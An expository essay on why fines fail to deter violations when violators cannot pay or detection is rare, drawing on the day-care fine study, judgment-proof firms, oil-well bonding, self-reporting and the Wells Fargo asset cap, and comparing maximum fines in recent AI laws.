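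"A Fine Is a Price" (Gneezy and Rustichini, 2000) reports a study of parents who arrived late to collect their children from ten day-care centers. After four weeks of counting late arrivals, six of the centers introduced a fine of 10 shekels (about $3) per child for parents who came more than ten minutes late. They dropped the fine after 12 weeks, and the count continued for another four. Lateness at these six centers rose to almost twice its earlier level and did not fall when the fine ended. There was no such rise at the other four centers, which had no fine.

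The low fine alone cannot explain this result. Detection was close to certain, and parents who valued the extra time at more than 10 shekels had reason to keep coming late. But before the fine they could come late without paying, so introducing it should have reduced lateness slightly or left it unchanged.

One explanation is that parents had felt guilty about keeping a teacher waiting, and the fine turned her time into something they could buy. Gneezy and Rustichini also suggest that the fine gave information to parents, who had not known what a center would do about repeated lateness. If a parent had feared a 5% chance of losing a place worth 1,000 shekels to the family, the expected penalty was 50 shekels. If the parent then concluded from a 10-shekel fine that the center would do nothing worse, the expected penalty would fall by 80%.

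Later evidence is mixed. In *Is a Fine Still a Price?*, Metcalf, Satterthwaite and colleagues asked people in an online survey how they would behave in the same situation. Fines reduced the lateness that people expected of themselves, and their moral view of lateness did not shift as the guilt explanation would predict. However, people may not know how they would behave after a few weeks of paying. Actual delays fell in a French city that introduced fines at its municipal day-care centers. The city had involved parents in designing the scheme, based the fine on the length of the delay and the parents' income, and kept the power to exclude a child as a last resort.

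Results from ten day-care centers are weak evidence of how corporations behave, and a company may not feel any guilt that a fine could displace. The explanation based on information applies more readily to companies. A company that worried about an untested regulator may relax once it sees another company pay $250,000 for a violation worth millions.

### Why large companies' fines fall short

The simplest reason fines can fail to deter is that the law limits their size. American federal law generally caps a convicted company's fine at the largest of a fixed statutory amount, twice the company's gain from the offense, and twice the victims' loss. If the fine is twice the gain, the expected penalty exceeds the gain only when the probability of detection is above 50%. Dyck and colleagues estimated that about a third of corporate frauds are detected. At that rate, the fine would have to be more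 than three times the gain for the expected penalty to exceed it.

Fines also fall short when they cover only part of the period in which the company profited. The six-year cartel with a 15% yearly chance of being caught can expect to gain $4.15 million if being caught ends it. If the fine equals one year's gain of $1 million, the expected penalty is only about $620,000. Delay reduces the penalty further. The Clippers paid their $30 million six years after the first endorsement deals. For a business that could earn 8% a year on its money, that equals paying about $19 million at the start.

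Settlements are usually much smaller than the largest fine the law allows, but this does not always weaken deterrence. Suppose an authority has a 60% chance of winning a $100 million fine in court, and a trial would cost each side $5 million. The authority should accept any offer above $55 million, and the company should be willing to pay up to $65 million. A $60 million settlement equals the average fine the company could expect from a trial. Deterrence weakens if the authority accepts much less than that because it is short of staff or wants a quick result. It also weakens if the company can deduct part of the payment from its taxable income, which American law allows for some restitution but not for fines.

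Even a fine that makes a violation unprofitable for the company may not deter the person who decides on it. Suppose a manager will receive a $2 million bonus for meeting a sales target that the division can reach only by exceeding a cap. The violation brings the company $10 million and the expected fine is $15 million, so shareholders would want the manager to comply. But if the fine arrives four years later, when the manager has moved to another employer and kept the bonus, the manager's own expected penalty may be close to zero. A larger fine gives shareholders more reason to withhold bonuses for several years or check the division more closely. But they have to suspect a problem first, and the manager has reason to hide it from them as well as from the regulator.

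### Maximum fines in AI laws

The maximum fine under the European Union's AI Act is a share of a company's worldwide annual revenue or a fixed amount, whichever is higher. It is 7% or €35 million for prohibited uses of AI, and 3% or €15 million for most other violations, including those by developers of general-purpose models. The European Commission gained the power to fine those developers in August 2026.

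California's law on the most advanced AI models, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. New York's similar law, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, allows fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

Google's parent company, Alphabet, had revenue of about $400 billion in 2025. The table compares the maximum fines for a company of that size with those for a hypothetical developer with revenue of $50 billion.

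| Law | Maximum at $400 billion in revenue | Maximum at $50 billion in revenue |
|---|---|---|
| EU, prohibited uses | $28 billion | $3.5 billion |
| EU, general-purpose models | $12 billion | $1.5 billion |
| California, per violation | $1 million (0.00025% of revenue) | $1 million (0.002%) |
| New York, later violations | $3 million (0.00075%) | $3 million (0.006%) |

Whether a fine deters a violation depends on how much the violator gains from it, not on the size of the company. If a developer fails to publish a document that would cost $200,000 to prepare, a $1 million fine is enough as long as the chance of punishment is above 20%. This holds even for Alphabet, which takes in $1 million about every 80 seconds.

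The state fines look weak when compliance could delay a product. Suppose the developer with $50 billion in revenue discovers a serious incident just before releasing a new model, and reporting it would cost the company 1% of one month's revenue. Keeping quiet would be worth about $42 million. Neither a single $1 million fine nor New York's $3 million fine could deter that, even if detection were certain. Under the European maximum of $1.5 billion, a 3% chance of punishment would be enough. The actual fine could be lower, however, because the Commission must consider how serious the violation was and how long it lasted. A state might raise its total fine by counting one course of conduct as many violations.

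### What repeat offending shows

In 2004 Warner-Lambert, a subsidiary of the drug company Pfizer, pleaded guilty to promoting the epilepsy drug Neurontin for uses that regulators had not approved, and agreed to pay $430 million. Neurontin had brought in about $2.7 billion in 2003 alone. Five years later Pfizer agreed to pay $2.3 billion, mostly for promoting the painkiller Bextra and other drugs in similar ways. A federal prosecutor said some of this conduct took place while Pfizer was negotiating the Neurontin settlement.

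The second payment was the largest US health care fraud settlement at the time. It amounted to less than three weeks of Pfizer's 2008 sales, or a little over a quarter of that year's $8.1 billion profit. Neither comparison shows whether the offense was profitable, because most of Pfizer's sales were unrelated to it. The Neurontin offenses also began before Pfizer bought Warner-Lambert in 2000, so the two cases do not show that the same managers reoffended after being punished.

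Repeat offending is fairly common among large companies. Lisa Monaco, then the US deputy attorney general, said in October 2021 that 10% to 20% of significant corporate criminal settlements involved companies that had settled with the Justice Department before. In Ormosi's sample of firms caught in European cartels, 19% were repeat offenders.

These figures do not prove that the fines were too small, because a large company has many more opportunities to break rules than a small one. Suppose a company has 200 divisions and deterrence works so well that each has only a 1% chance of a violation in a given year. The company still has an 87% chance of at least one violation that year. A better test would compare similar companies that faced different expected penalties, or the same company before and after the penalty changed.

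The authority may have intended the company to pay repeatedly, if it set the fine at the harm divided by the probability of detection (h/p) and the company gains more than the harm it causes. This defense does not work for an absolute cap. It also requires that someone set the fine by estimating h and p, and a fixed limit of $1 million per violation does not suggest that anyone did.

Companies may also lose far more than the fine. *The Cost to Firms of Cooking the Books* (Karpoff, Lee and Martin, 2008) studied American companies that regulators had penalized for misstating their accounts. The loss from damaged reputation, measured by the fall in share prices, was more than seven times all the legal penalties combined. A fine that is small compared with the gain might therefore be sufficient punishment when combined with the loss of reputation.

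That finding is less reassuring for many caps. Investors who have been misled by a company's accounts will demand better terms before they trust it again, but people who breathe a plant's excess emissions are often not its customers. In a 2005 study of environmental violations, Karpoff and two other colleagues found that companies' market value fell by about the amount of the legal penalties, with little sign of further loss of reputation. When the victims do no business with the violator, the legal penalty may have to provide nearly all of the deterrence.

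## Violators who cannot pay

A violator cannot pay more than they own, so the effective penalty for breaking a cap is the smaller of the fine, f, and the violator's wealth, w. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, gives the example of a person who owns $30,000 and treats a court award of $100,000 the same as one of $30,000. Shavell calls anyone who cannot pay in full "judgment-proof", though some lawyers reserve the term for people who own nothing.

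### Assets and care

Shavell's model is about accidents. An injurer chooses how much care to take, x, measured by what it costs. More care lowers the chance of an accident, r(x), but each extra dollar of care lowers it by less than the one before. If an accident would do harm h, the best level of care for society is the one that minimizes

x + r(x)h.

Under strict liability, injurers are liable for every accident they cause, however careful they were. If a risk-neutral injurer's assets w are less than the harm h, the injurer minimizes x + r(x)w, the cost of care plus the expected payment for an accident. Because an accident costs the injurer less than it costs society, the injurer takes too little care. Shavell proves that people with very few assets take no care, and that above some level of wealth, care rises with assets.

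Under a negligence rule, injurers pay only if they took less care than the law requires. Shavell assumes that the law requires the level of care that is best for society. Suppose a workshop owner has three options and an accident would do $100,000 of harm.

| Care | Cost of care | Chance of an accident | Cost of care plus average harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 10% | $10,000 |
| Some | $1,000 | 6% | $7,000 |
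| Full | $3,000 | 3% | $6,000 |

Full care is best for society. Under strict liability, an owner with less than $25,000 takes no care, and only an owner with more than about $67,000 takes full care. Under a negligence rule that requires full care, an owner needs only about $33,000 to choose it. For example, an owner with $40,000 who takes some care can expect to pay $3,400 under either rule. Full care costs this owner an average of $4,200 under strict liability, because the owner must still pay if an accident happens, but only $3,000 under negligence, because an owner who takes full care isn't liable.

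A cap resembles the negligence rule, because an actor that stays below the limit pays no fine, but it avoids one weakness of that rule. Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan point out in *Disappearing Defendants v. Judgment Proof Injurers* that negligent injurers can often escape liability by showing that the accident would have happened anyway. With that defense, the owner with $40,000 would pay only for the three percentage points of risk that full care would have removed. Taking only some care would cost $2,200 on average, so the owner would no longer take full care. Someone who breaks a cap has no such defense, because the authority has to prove only the excess.

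A shortage of assets also affects which activities people take up. In another of Shavell's examples, a nuclear plant could cause billions of dollars in losses, but an electric utility worth $100 million builds it because the utility can lose only $100 million. The negligence rule does not solve this problem, because a careful operator pays nothing for the remaining risk.

### Violators who escape and violators who cannot pay

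In 1983 J. S. Summers published an article on the "disappearing defendant", and economists later used that term interchangeably with "judgment-proof". Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan instead use "disappearing defendant" for an injurer who sometimes escapes liability altogether and "judgment-proof" for one who owes more than he or she owns.

In Shavell's basic model, limited assets weaken the incentive to take care in the same way as a chance of escaping liability. Suppose the award for an accident is $100,000. An injurer who is always held liable but owns only $30,000 has the same incentive as a rich injurer who has a 30% chance of being held liable, because both pay an average of $30,000 per accident. Multiplying the award helps only with the rich injurer. If the court raises it to about $333,000, the rich injurer's average payment rises to $100,000, while the poor injurer still pays $30,000.

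The two problems also have different effects when violators can choose the size of the violation. Suppose a fishing company gains $20,000 from each tonne it catches over its quota, and the fine is $100,000 a tonne. If the company can pay any fine but the authority catches only half of all violators, each extra tonne costs the company $50,000 on average, so it keeps to its quota. If the authority catches every violator but can collect at most $1 million from this company, the amount the company pays stops rising after ten tonnes, and overfishing becomes profitable above 50 tonnes. The company will then either comply or exceed its quota by a very large amount. Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan find the same pattern for accidents in which care reduces the size of the harm. A judgment-proof injurer takes either the best level of care or none.

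### How rare detection makes rich firms judgment-proof

Suppose that the firm in the running example, which gains $10 million from exceeding a cap, owns $60 million. Since its expected penalty cannot exceed pw, the authority can deter it only if

p > g/w = $10 million/$60 million,

or one in six. The firm can easily pay the $20 million fine needed when the authority catches half of all violators, but not the $100 million needed when it catches one in ten. In the second case the expected penalty is at most $6 million, even if the law allows a fine of $1 billion.

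Whether a firm is judgment-proof therefore depends on the enforcement policy. At a detection probability of 1%, even a firm that owns $900 million is judgment-proof, although it would gain only $10 million from the violation.

Polinsky and Shavell assumed that all violators were equally wealthy when they argued for the largest possible fine. When wealth varies, an authority that cuts inspections and raises fines stops deterring the poorest firms first. Suppose a cap applies to 100 firms, each of which would gain $10 million by breaking it. Thirty firms own $30 million each, 50 own $60 million each and 20 own $200 million each.

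| Detection probability | Fine needed | Firms that break the cap |
|---|---|---|
| 35% | $29 million | 0 |
| 20% | $50 million | 30 |
| 10% | $100 million | 80 |
| 4% | $250 million | 100 |

Deterrence depends on the wealth a firm has left after its other debts, so an unpaid fine can weaken the threat of the next one. If the firm with $60 million owes $45 million for an earlier violation, it has only $15 million left to lose, and the authority would have to catch more than two-thirds of violators to deter it.

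### Deliberate judgment-proofing

Owners can also arrange to have few assets that others can seize. Accidents involving taxis and hired cars in New York City rose by 41% in the 1990s, and many victims who won in court could not collect. The owners' main assets were their medallions, the permits to operate a cab, which were worth about $275,000 each. *Strategic Judgment Proofing* (Che and Spier, 2008) reports that owners often borrowed so much against a medallion that little was left for a victim who seized it. Owners of large fleets also divided them into companies that held only two or three medallions each. Some owners illegally borrowed more after a court had found them liable.

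Che and Spier show how such borrowing affects safety. In their example, an entrepreneur needs $300 to buy a medallion, which keeps its value, and will earn $200 from the business. An accident would cause $1,000 of harm. Precautions that cost the entrepreneur $18 in effort would cut the chance of an accident from 20% to 10%, reducing the average harm to victims by $100.

If the entrepreneur borrows $300 against the medallion, an accident means losing the $200 in earnings. Precautions are then worth $20 to the entrepreneur, who takes them because they cost only $18. But the entrepreneur can also borrow $200 against the earnings and spend the money at once. The lender charges no extra interest, because a secured lender is repaid before the victims. An accident now costs the entrepreneur nothing, so the entrepreneur stops taking precautions. In the general version of the model, a firm that can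 borrow freely borrows against all its future earnings and takes no precautions, even if it could originally have paid for any harm it might do.

The damage comes from borrowing too much, not from secured lending as such. If the victims ranked ahead of the lender, the lender would charge about 11% interest on the $300 loan to cover the risk of not being repaid. The entrepreneur would then have only $167 at stake and would still not take the precautions.

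The firm with $60 million could weaken a fine in the same way. If it borrows $45 million against its factory and pays the money to its shareholders, the authority can collect only $15 million. The detection probability needed to deter it rises from one in six to two in three. If the firm borrows more than $50 million, no fine will deter it even if detection is certain.

Shipping companies and oil traders responded quickly when the United States effectively removed the limits on liability for oil spills in 1990. Van 't Veld, Rausser and Simon (1997), in *The Judgment Proof Opportunity*, cite press reports that shipowners were preparing to put each tanker in a separate company. One Texas trader offered to own refiners' oil until it reached them, and so bear the liability risk, for at least 10 cents a barrel. Single-ship companies owned 29.6% of the ocean-going tankers trading in the United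 States in 1980 and 45.5% in 1991. Most of that period came before the 1990 change, so the figures do not show how much of the increase the change caused.

Van ’t Veld and colleagues also dispute the economist Beard's claim that firms with few assets may take too much care. Beard reasoned that a firm facing bankruptcy after an accident gets a discount on safety, because the money it spends would otherwise go to victims. Van ’t Veld and colleagues reply that shareholders would take any spare money out of such a firm as dividends, so each dollar spent on safety would cost them a full dollar.

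Companies can also move dangerous work to firms with few assets to lose. Ringleb and Wiggins (1990), in *Liability and Large-Scale, Long-term Hazards*, studied hazards that cause disease many years after exposure, which gives a company time to move its assets out of claimants' reach. Che and Spier report that Ringleb and Wiggins attributed a 20% increase in the number of small American corporations between 1967 and 1980 to large companies handing over risky activities. But a 2002 study by Brooks, also cited by Che and Spier, found that the oil industry had on the whole brought more of its operations in-house as liability grew. One reason may be that a careless contractor's accidents can still hurt the company that hired it.

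### Evidence from polluters and oil wells

A change in the liability of parent companies provides a cleaner test. Under limited liability, a company's shareholders, including any parent company, normally risk only what they have invested in it. Under the American Superfund law, the Environmental Protection Agency can make polluters clean up toxic sites, at an average cost of $43 million. In 1998 the Supreme Court ruled in *United States v. Bestfoods* that a parent is liable as the operator of a subsidiary's site only if the parent itself ran the facility. Some regional appeals courts had held parents liable if they were merely able to control the subsidiary, while others had already applied a narrow standard.

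Akey and Appel (2020), in *The Limits of Limited Liability*, used data on 6,953 parent companies to compare plants in the two groups of regions before and after the ruling. They compared plants that had the same parent or used the same chemicals. In the five years after the ruling, plants whose parents had gained protection increased their toxic ground pollution by 5% to 9% relative to the others. They also made 15% to 17% fewer changes to their production processes to reduce pollution. Output and employment did not measurably change, so the plants apparently polluted more because they took less care, not because they produced more.

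The increase was concentrated in subsidiaries that were close to insolvency. Shavell's model predicts this, because a parent's liability matters only if the subsidiary cannot pay. The effect is modest, though. Because the study measured all pollution, legal or not, it is better evidence about how much care subsidiaries take than about whether they decide to break a cap.

Until 2002, a small oil or gas producer in Texas could go bankrupt or walk away and leave the state with its unplugged wells, which can leak methane and contaminate groundwater. A 2001 law required all operators to obtain a bond, which commits an outside company to pay if the operator does not. Each operator had to comply when it renewed its annual license, in a month between March 2002 and February 2003 that the regulator had assigned. Boomhower (2019), in *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow*, used this timing to measure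 the law's effects.

In the year the rule took effect, 28.3% of the smallest fifth of producers left the industry, compared with 16.5% the year before. Among the largest fifth, the share was about 7% in both years. Companies leaving the industry abandoned about three wells a month, down from about 16. Boomhower also found that violations of water protection rules fell by almost a quarter and blowouts (uncontrolled releases from wells) by more than two-thirds. Using Louisiana as a comparison, he estimated that blowouts fell by about half.

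Small drillers accounted for the improvement in water protection, while large drillers' violations hardly changed, according to the American Economic Association's *Risky business* (2019). If generally tighter enforcement had been the cause, large companies should have responded too. The bond gave small operators something to lose, but the companies that sold bonds also judged how risky each operator was, and the operators with the worst records left the industry. The results show that limited assets had been protecting careless operators, but they don't show how much a given operator improves when it has more at stake.

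A company can also sell an asset before the liability falls due. Armitage, Boomhower and Hausman (2026), in *Cutting Costs or Cutting Corners*, followed hundreds of thousands of wells in four states. About 8% changed operators in a typical year, and buyers of low-value wells tended to be smaller than the sellers. According to NBER's *Asset Transfers and End-of-Life Management of Oil and Gas Wells* (2026), idle wells that had changed hands were 5 percentage points less likely than other idle wells to have been plugged five years later. Plugging a well typically costs $20,000 to $180,000.

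Small companies may buy old wells because they can run them more cheaply, which would be a good reason for the sales but does not explain why fewer of the idle wells were plugged. That difference remained after the researchers allowed for each well's age, depth and output. In Resources for the Future's *How Do Oil Wells Become Orphans*, Armitage adds that many operators never formally go bankrupt. They stop filing reports, and the state loses track of them. Such an operator is both hard to find and judgment-proof, so finding it may achieve little. Armitage also describes a concern that pressing a company too hard will push it into bankruptcy, which may make regulators slower to enforce the rules.

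### What else a violator can lose

The condition p > g/w may seem too pessimistic, because a violator can lose more than the assets it had before the violation. The authority may be able to seize the gain, and punishment may also reduce the violator's future income and damage its reputation.

If a firm still has the gain g when the authority catches the violation, it can lose at most w + g, where w is its other wealth. The authority then needs a detection probability above g/(w + g), compared with g/w if the firm no longer has the gain. For a gain of $10 million, the difference is large for poor firms and negligible for rich ones.

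| Firm's other assets | Detection needed if the gain is gone | Detection needed if the authority can seize the gain |
|---|---|---|
| $10 million | 100% | 50% |
| $20 million | 50% | 33% |
| $60 million | 17% | 14% |
| $200 million | 5% | 4.8% |

Seizing the gain is never enough to deter a violator who has no other assets, because returning the gain only leaves them where they started. Owners can also pay the gain out to themselves before the authority acts, as the taxi owners did with borrowed money.

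A firm's future income can matter more than its current assets. Armitage explains that a company has reason to declare bankruptcy only if its liabilities exceed the profits it expects to earn. Suppose a firm has just $20 million in cash and equipment but expects to earn $8 million a year indefinitely. If its owners could earn 10% a year elsewhere, the business is worth $80 million to them, and they would rather put in their own money to pay a $60 million fine than lose the business. So w is $80 million and the necessary detection probability is 12.5%, whereas the firm's current assets alone would suggest 50%. Old wells are a problem because a company whose wells are nearly exhausted has few profits left to protect. Future profits also fail to deter owners who can close one company and carry on the same business through another.

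The law often protects an individual's future income from collection. In *The Judgment-Proof Society*, Gilles (2006) argues that most Americans are judgment-proof against large claims because the law shields much of their income, homes, trusts and pensions from creditors, not because they are poor. Bankruptcy can then cancel the remaining debt. Gilles is writing about lawsuits by injured people, and the argument applies less fully to caps because American bankruptcy law generally does not let individuals cancel fines they owe to the government. Even so, the authority may have to collect a fine slowly from whatever income the law leaves unprotected.

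A loss of reputation can make up for a fine that is too small, but it adds no deterrent for shareholders once the fine is large enough to bankrupt the company. The large losses of reputation that Karpoff, Lee and Martin found were falls in share prices, and shareholders can't lose more than the full value of their shares, which already includes the value of the company's reputation. Managers, however, have to look for work under their own names after the company is gone. The threat to their careers may deter them even when the company has nothing left to lose, provided that the investigation shows who made the decision.

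## What can be done when fines cannot deter

A fine cannot deter a violator whose gain exceeds pw, the detection probability times the violator's wealth. An authority can respond by catching more violations, ensuring there is more money to collect, threatening something other than a fine, or making the violation impossible. For example, the firm that owns $60 million and gains $10 million from exceeding a cap will comply if p rises above 17% or, with p at 10%, if the authority can collect more than $100 million.

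### Catching more violations

Metering works on both rich and poor violators. When the probability of detection is close to 100%, as it was for sulfur dioxide, a fine can deter a firm that owns only slightly more than it would gain from a violation. But metering requires a fixed point through which the capped quantity passes, and secret payments to a basketball player do not pass through one.

Employees often know about violations that no inspector would find. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the money it collects when their information leads to penalties above $1 million. If a firm loses its entire $60 million, the award could be $18 million. But if the firm has only $2 million left, the award is at most $600,000, which may not make up for a ruined career. The authority may need to fund rewards from another source when violators cannot pay.

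Violators will also report themselves if doing so is cheap enough. Kaplow and Shavell (1994), in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, show that a risk-neutral violator reports if the reduced penalty, r, is no larger than the expected penalty for keeping quiet:

r ≤ pf.

If the fine for self-reporting, r, equals the expected fine for not reporting, pf, deterrence does not change, but the authority no longer has to examine the firms that report. Suppose 300 of 1,000 firms break a cap, and the authority examines 10% of firms at $50,000 each. Without self-reporting, it pays for 100 examinations. If all 300 violators report, it pays for only 70, which is 10% of the other 700 firms, and saves $1.5 million.

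Self-reporting does not remove the limit set by wealth. At a detection probability of 10%, the firm with $60 million would pay at most $6 million to report itself, so it would violate the cap, report the violation and keep $4 million. But the authority could use its savings to examine more firms. If it still carried out 100 examinations, each firm that did not report would face about a 14% chance of detection, not far below the 17% needed to deter the $60 million firm.

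The savings from self-reporting depend on how the authority finds violations. Kaplow and Shavell point out that a police officer at the roadside has to stay there even if some drivers report their own speeding. In the example, self-reporting saves money only if handling a report and collecting the payment costs less than about $5,600.

Many violators do not report themselves because the discount for doing so is too small. If the chance of being caught is 10%, the fine for those who report themselves has to be at least 90% below the full fine. If an authority only halves the fine, the only firms that will report themselves are those that put their chance of being caught at 50% or more. Kaplow and Shavell think that actual discounts are often too small. They add that some violators underestimate the risk of punishment or do not know that they have broken a rule.

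Cartels are a special case because each member can report the others. The US Justice Department offers full leniency to the first member that does so. Suppose the authority has a 10% chance of finding a cartel by itself and would fine each member $100 million. If a member also sees a 50% chance that another member will confess, its own chance of being caught is

1 − (0.9 × 0.5) = 55%.

Keeping quiet now costs $55 million on average instead of $10 million. The main objection to leniency is that a firm could profit from a cartel for years and then confess without paying a fine. Granting leniency only to the first member to confess limits this problem, since the others still pay and no member can be sure of being first. This restriction does not help when a boat exceeds its quota on its own. If the crew could avoid fines by reporting every violation, the quota would not limit their catch.

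### Making sure there is money to collect

An authority can bar firms from operating unless they own enough to pay the fine. To deter a violation worth g, each firm must own at least g/p, where p is the detection probability. In the earlier example of 100 firms with different levels of wealth, a detection probability of 10% would require each firm to own more than $100 million, which would exclude 80 of them. At 35%, every firm could operate.

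Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, analyzes this trade-off for accidents. A minimum asset requirement keeps out people who would take little care because they have little to lose, but it also keeps out some whose activity is worth more than the harm it risks. The best minimum is always less than the full harm a person could cause. Someone who owns $99,000 and could do $100,000 of harm has nearly the right incentive to take care, so excluding that person prevents very little harm and may lose a useful activity.

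Compulsory insurance excludes fewer people. Shavell gives the example of a person who owns $100,000 and has a 1% chance of causing $1 million of harm. Without insurance, the person's expected liability is $1,000. If the law requires $500,000 of coverage, the person pays a $5,000 premium and so has more reason to give up an activity whose benefits don't justify its risk.

Insurance also makes people more careful if the insurer can observe how careful they are. In the same example, lowering the chance of an accident by a tenth of a percentage point would save an uninsured person $100 but cut an insured person's premium by $500. Shavell proves that when insurers can observe care, the best insurance requirement is better than the best minimum asset requirement.

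When insurers cannot observe care, insurance can make people more careless. In one of Shavell's examples, put into thousands of dollars, an accident would do $100,000 of harm, and spending $2,490 on care cuts its probability from 15% to 10%. An owner with $50,000 takes care, because it reduces the owner's average payment by $2,500. If the law requires enough insurance to bring assets and coverage to about $87,000, the owner has at most about $46,300 left to lose after paying the premium. Care would then save the owner less than $2,320, so the owner stops taking it. Requiring only a minimum of $50,000 in assets would have kept this owner careful.

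Insurance is a poor remedy for most caps because exceeding a cap is usually deliberate. If an insurer paid the fine, the violator would keep the gain and lose nothing unless the premium rose afterwards. Shavell notes that the law already bars people from insuring against criminal fines and some civil penalties.

A bond avoids this problem if the violator ultimately bears the loss. It also prevents owners from emptying the company before the authority acts, because someone else already holds the money. The usual objection is that bonds are too small. Texas has let operators cover up to ten oil or gas wells with a single $25,000 bond, although plugging one well can cost several times that. In the Texas Observer article *Dying Oil Companies' Parting Gift*, Virginia Palacios of the group Commission Shift said that taxpayers would end up paying to plug wells left by bankrupt companies.

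Larger bonds would drive more small firms out of business, but the Texas evidence suggests that the economic loss would be smaller than one might expect. Boomhower found that most of the production small firms gave up moved to larger firms with better environmental records. Some high-cost production stopped altogether, but it may have been doing more harm than good.

The law can also increase what can be collected by making a richer party liable too, such as a parent company, a general contractor or a lender. Shavell expects this to work much like insurance. A parent that can observe its subsidiary will insist on care, which fits Akey and Appel's finding that subsidiaries polluted more once their parents were protected from liability. A lender that cannot observe the borrower will charge more interest to cover the risk, leaving the borrower with less to lose. Backers may also hold less capital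 to limit their own losses. For these reasons, several economists favor making backers liable for only part of the harm.

### Prison and the loss of a license

Prison can add to the penalty when a violator has no money left to pay a larger fine. Suppose a business owner has $60 million, would gain $10 million by breaking a cap, and considers a prison sentence as bad as losing another $60 million. At a detection probability of 10%, a fine that takes all the owner's money is an expected penalty of $6 million, which is less than the gain. Adding the prison sentence raises the expected penalty to $12 million, which is enough to deter the violation.

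Prison is expensive for society, but self-reporting can reduce how often courts use it. Kaplow and Shavell show that an authority can threaten violators with prison if they keep quiet and require only a payment if they report themselves. In the example, an owner who had broken the cap would rather pay $12 million for certain than face a 10% chance of losing everything and going to prison.

This arrangement works less well when examiners make mistakes. If every guilty person reports, the only people left to punish are those the authority has wrongly found guilty. Kaplow and Shavell reply that innocent people would face the same risk if there were no self-reporting, and that the authority may want to lower the punishment to protect them. Few legislatures would be comfortable with a system that imprisoned only the innocent, even if it imprisoned fewer people overall.

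A company cannot be imprisoned, but the threat of prison can deter a manager who expects to have left by the time the company pays a fine. Imprisoning a manager requires proof of who decided to violate the cap, and usually a higher standard of proof than a fine does, so the probability of punishment may be lower.

Revoking a license takes away a firm's future profits without requiring the authority to collect money. This is useful against a firm that has hidden its cash but needs a license to keep earning. It does little to deter a firm with few future profits. It also harms customers and employees, which may make an authority reluctant to use it against a large firm.

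### The asset cap on Wells Fargo

An authority can also let a firm keep operating but stop it from growing. In 2016 it emerged that the American bank Wells Fargo had opened millions of accounts without customers' permission, and other scandals followed. On February 2, 2018, the Federal Reserve barred the bank from holding more total assets than it had at the end of 2017 (*Responding to widespread consumer abuses and compliance breakdowns by Wells Fargo*, 2018). The bank could still take deposits and make loans. Wells Fargo also agreed to replace four directors within the year.

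The Federal Reserve's limit on Wells Fargo was $1.95 trillion, and the bank expected it to cut 2018 profit by $300 million to $400 million (Schroeder and LaCapra, *Fed orders Wells Fargo to halt growth over compliance issues*, 2018). To have the limit lifted, the bank had to improve its governance and risk management and complete an outside review. The review had to satisfy both the regional Reserve Bank and the Federal Reserve's head of supervision (Paul, Weiss, *Implications of the Federal Reserve's Enforcement Action Against Wells Fargo*).

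Executives thought this would take about a year, as Levitt reported in *Wells Fargo executives plot life after $36 billion punishment* (2025), but it took more than seven. The bank had thousands of processes to check, and it spent months agreeing with the regulator on what "adopt and implement" meant. The Federal Reserve removed the cap on June 3, 2025, after finding that the bank had met the conditions (Federal Reserve, 2025). It ended the rest of the enforcement action on March 5, 2026 (Federal Reserve, 2026).

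Levitt put the lost profits at about $36 billion over the first seven years, or roughly $5 billion a year. The annual figure is at least 12 times the bank's own estimate for 2018. Levitt's estimate assumes that without the cap Wells Fargo would have grown in line with its main rivals, which is uncertain for a bank recovering from a scandal. But other large American banks did grow, increasing their assets by 18.5% to 141.8% between the end of 2017 and early 2025, according to *Wells Fargo's seven-year freeze sees rivals surge ahead*. After the cap was lifted, Wells Fargo reached $2.15 trillion in assets by the end of 2025, according to *Wells Fargo posts fastest assets growth among US G-Sibs*.

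Few fines have approached $36 billion, and the regulator did not have to estimate the bank's gain or collect anything. Detection was also easy because banks report their assets to regulators. During the pandemic, executives met daily to make sure the bank stayed under the limit.

The cap could not have deterred the original misconduct, because nobody expected such a punishment. Even after it was announced, more analysts raised their ratings of the bank than lowered them. The prospect of a similar cap now seems to worry other banks. In October 2024, Citigroup's shares fell 5% after its chief executive answered vaguely when asked whether the bank was under a secret asset cap.

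One objection is that the cap also hurt customers. When the government launched emergency loans for small businesses in 2020, Wells Fargo calculated that it could lend only $10 billion under the cap. The Federal Reserve loosened the cap for these loans, but the bank had arranged only about $120 million by the time the program's first $349 billion ran out.

Another criticism is that the asset cap took too long to work, at seven years. Campbell reported in *Wells shed its asset cap* that Karen Petrou of the consulting firm Federal Financial Analytics argued that supervisors should have increased the penalty if the bank kept failing to comply. A narrower restriction worked faster in 2016, when the regulator barred Wells Fargo from some acquisitions because its plan for an orderly shutdown was inadequate. The bank produced an acceptable plan within months. That was a much smaller task than repairing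 controls across the company, so the comparison does not show that a harsher penalty would have sped up the repairs.

A growth limit particularly suits a violator that becomes harder to punish as it grows, such as a company that has exceeded a cap on market share. Freezing its size stops it from gaining strength while the case continues, whereas a fine leaves it free to grow.

### Requiring approval and limiting what is possible

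An authority that cannot rely on penalties can require approval before anyone acts. Like other forms of prevention, this works even on firms with no assets. But the authority has to examine every applicant instead of a sample, and harmless applicants have to wait.

A rule that firms must ask for approval still needs enforcement, because a firm can go ahead without asking. Approval works best when someone controls a step that the firm cannot avoid. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), from the think tank CSIS, gives an example from shipping. Nearly all major oil ports require tankers to carry insurance against spills and collisions. In 2012 the United States and its European allies cut off this insurance for ships carrying Iranian crude. Those ships could no longer unload at those ports, so most of the world's tankers stopped taking Iranian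 crude, and the governments did not have to catch and fine each ship.

Physical limits prevent people from exceeding the cap unless they change the equipment. A speed limiter in a truck, for example, works whether or not the driver could pay a speeding fine. But drivers can tamper with limiters, so inspectors have to check the device instead of the speed. Using limiters is therefore an improvement only if tampering is easier to detect than speeding.

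Approval and physical limits are most valuable when one violation could do more harm than anyone could pay for. For smaller harms, fines are usually cheaper.

### Whether AI developers are judgment-proof

The largest AI companies could pay most of the fines in current AI laws, but a catastrophe caused by an AI system could do far more damage than those fines would cover. Researchers disagree about whether limited wealth is the main reason developers might take too little care.

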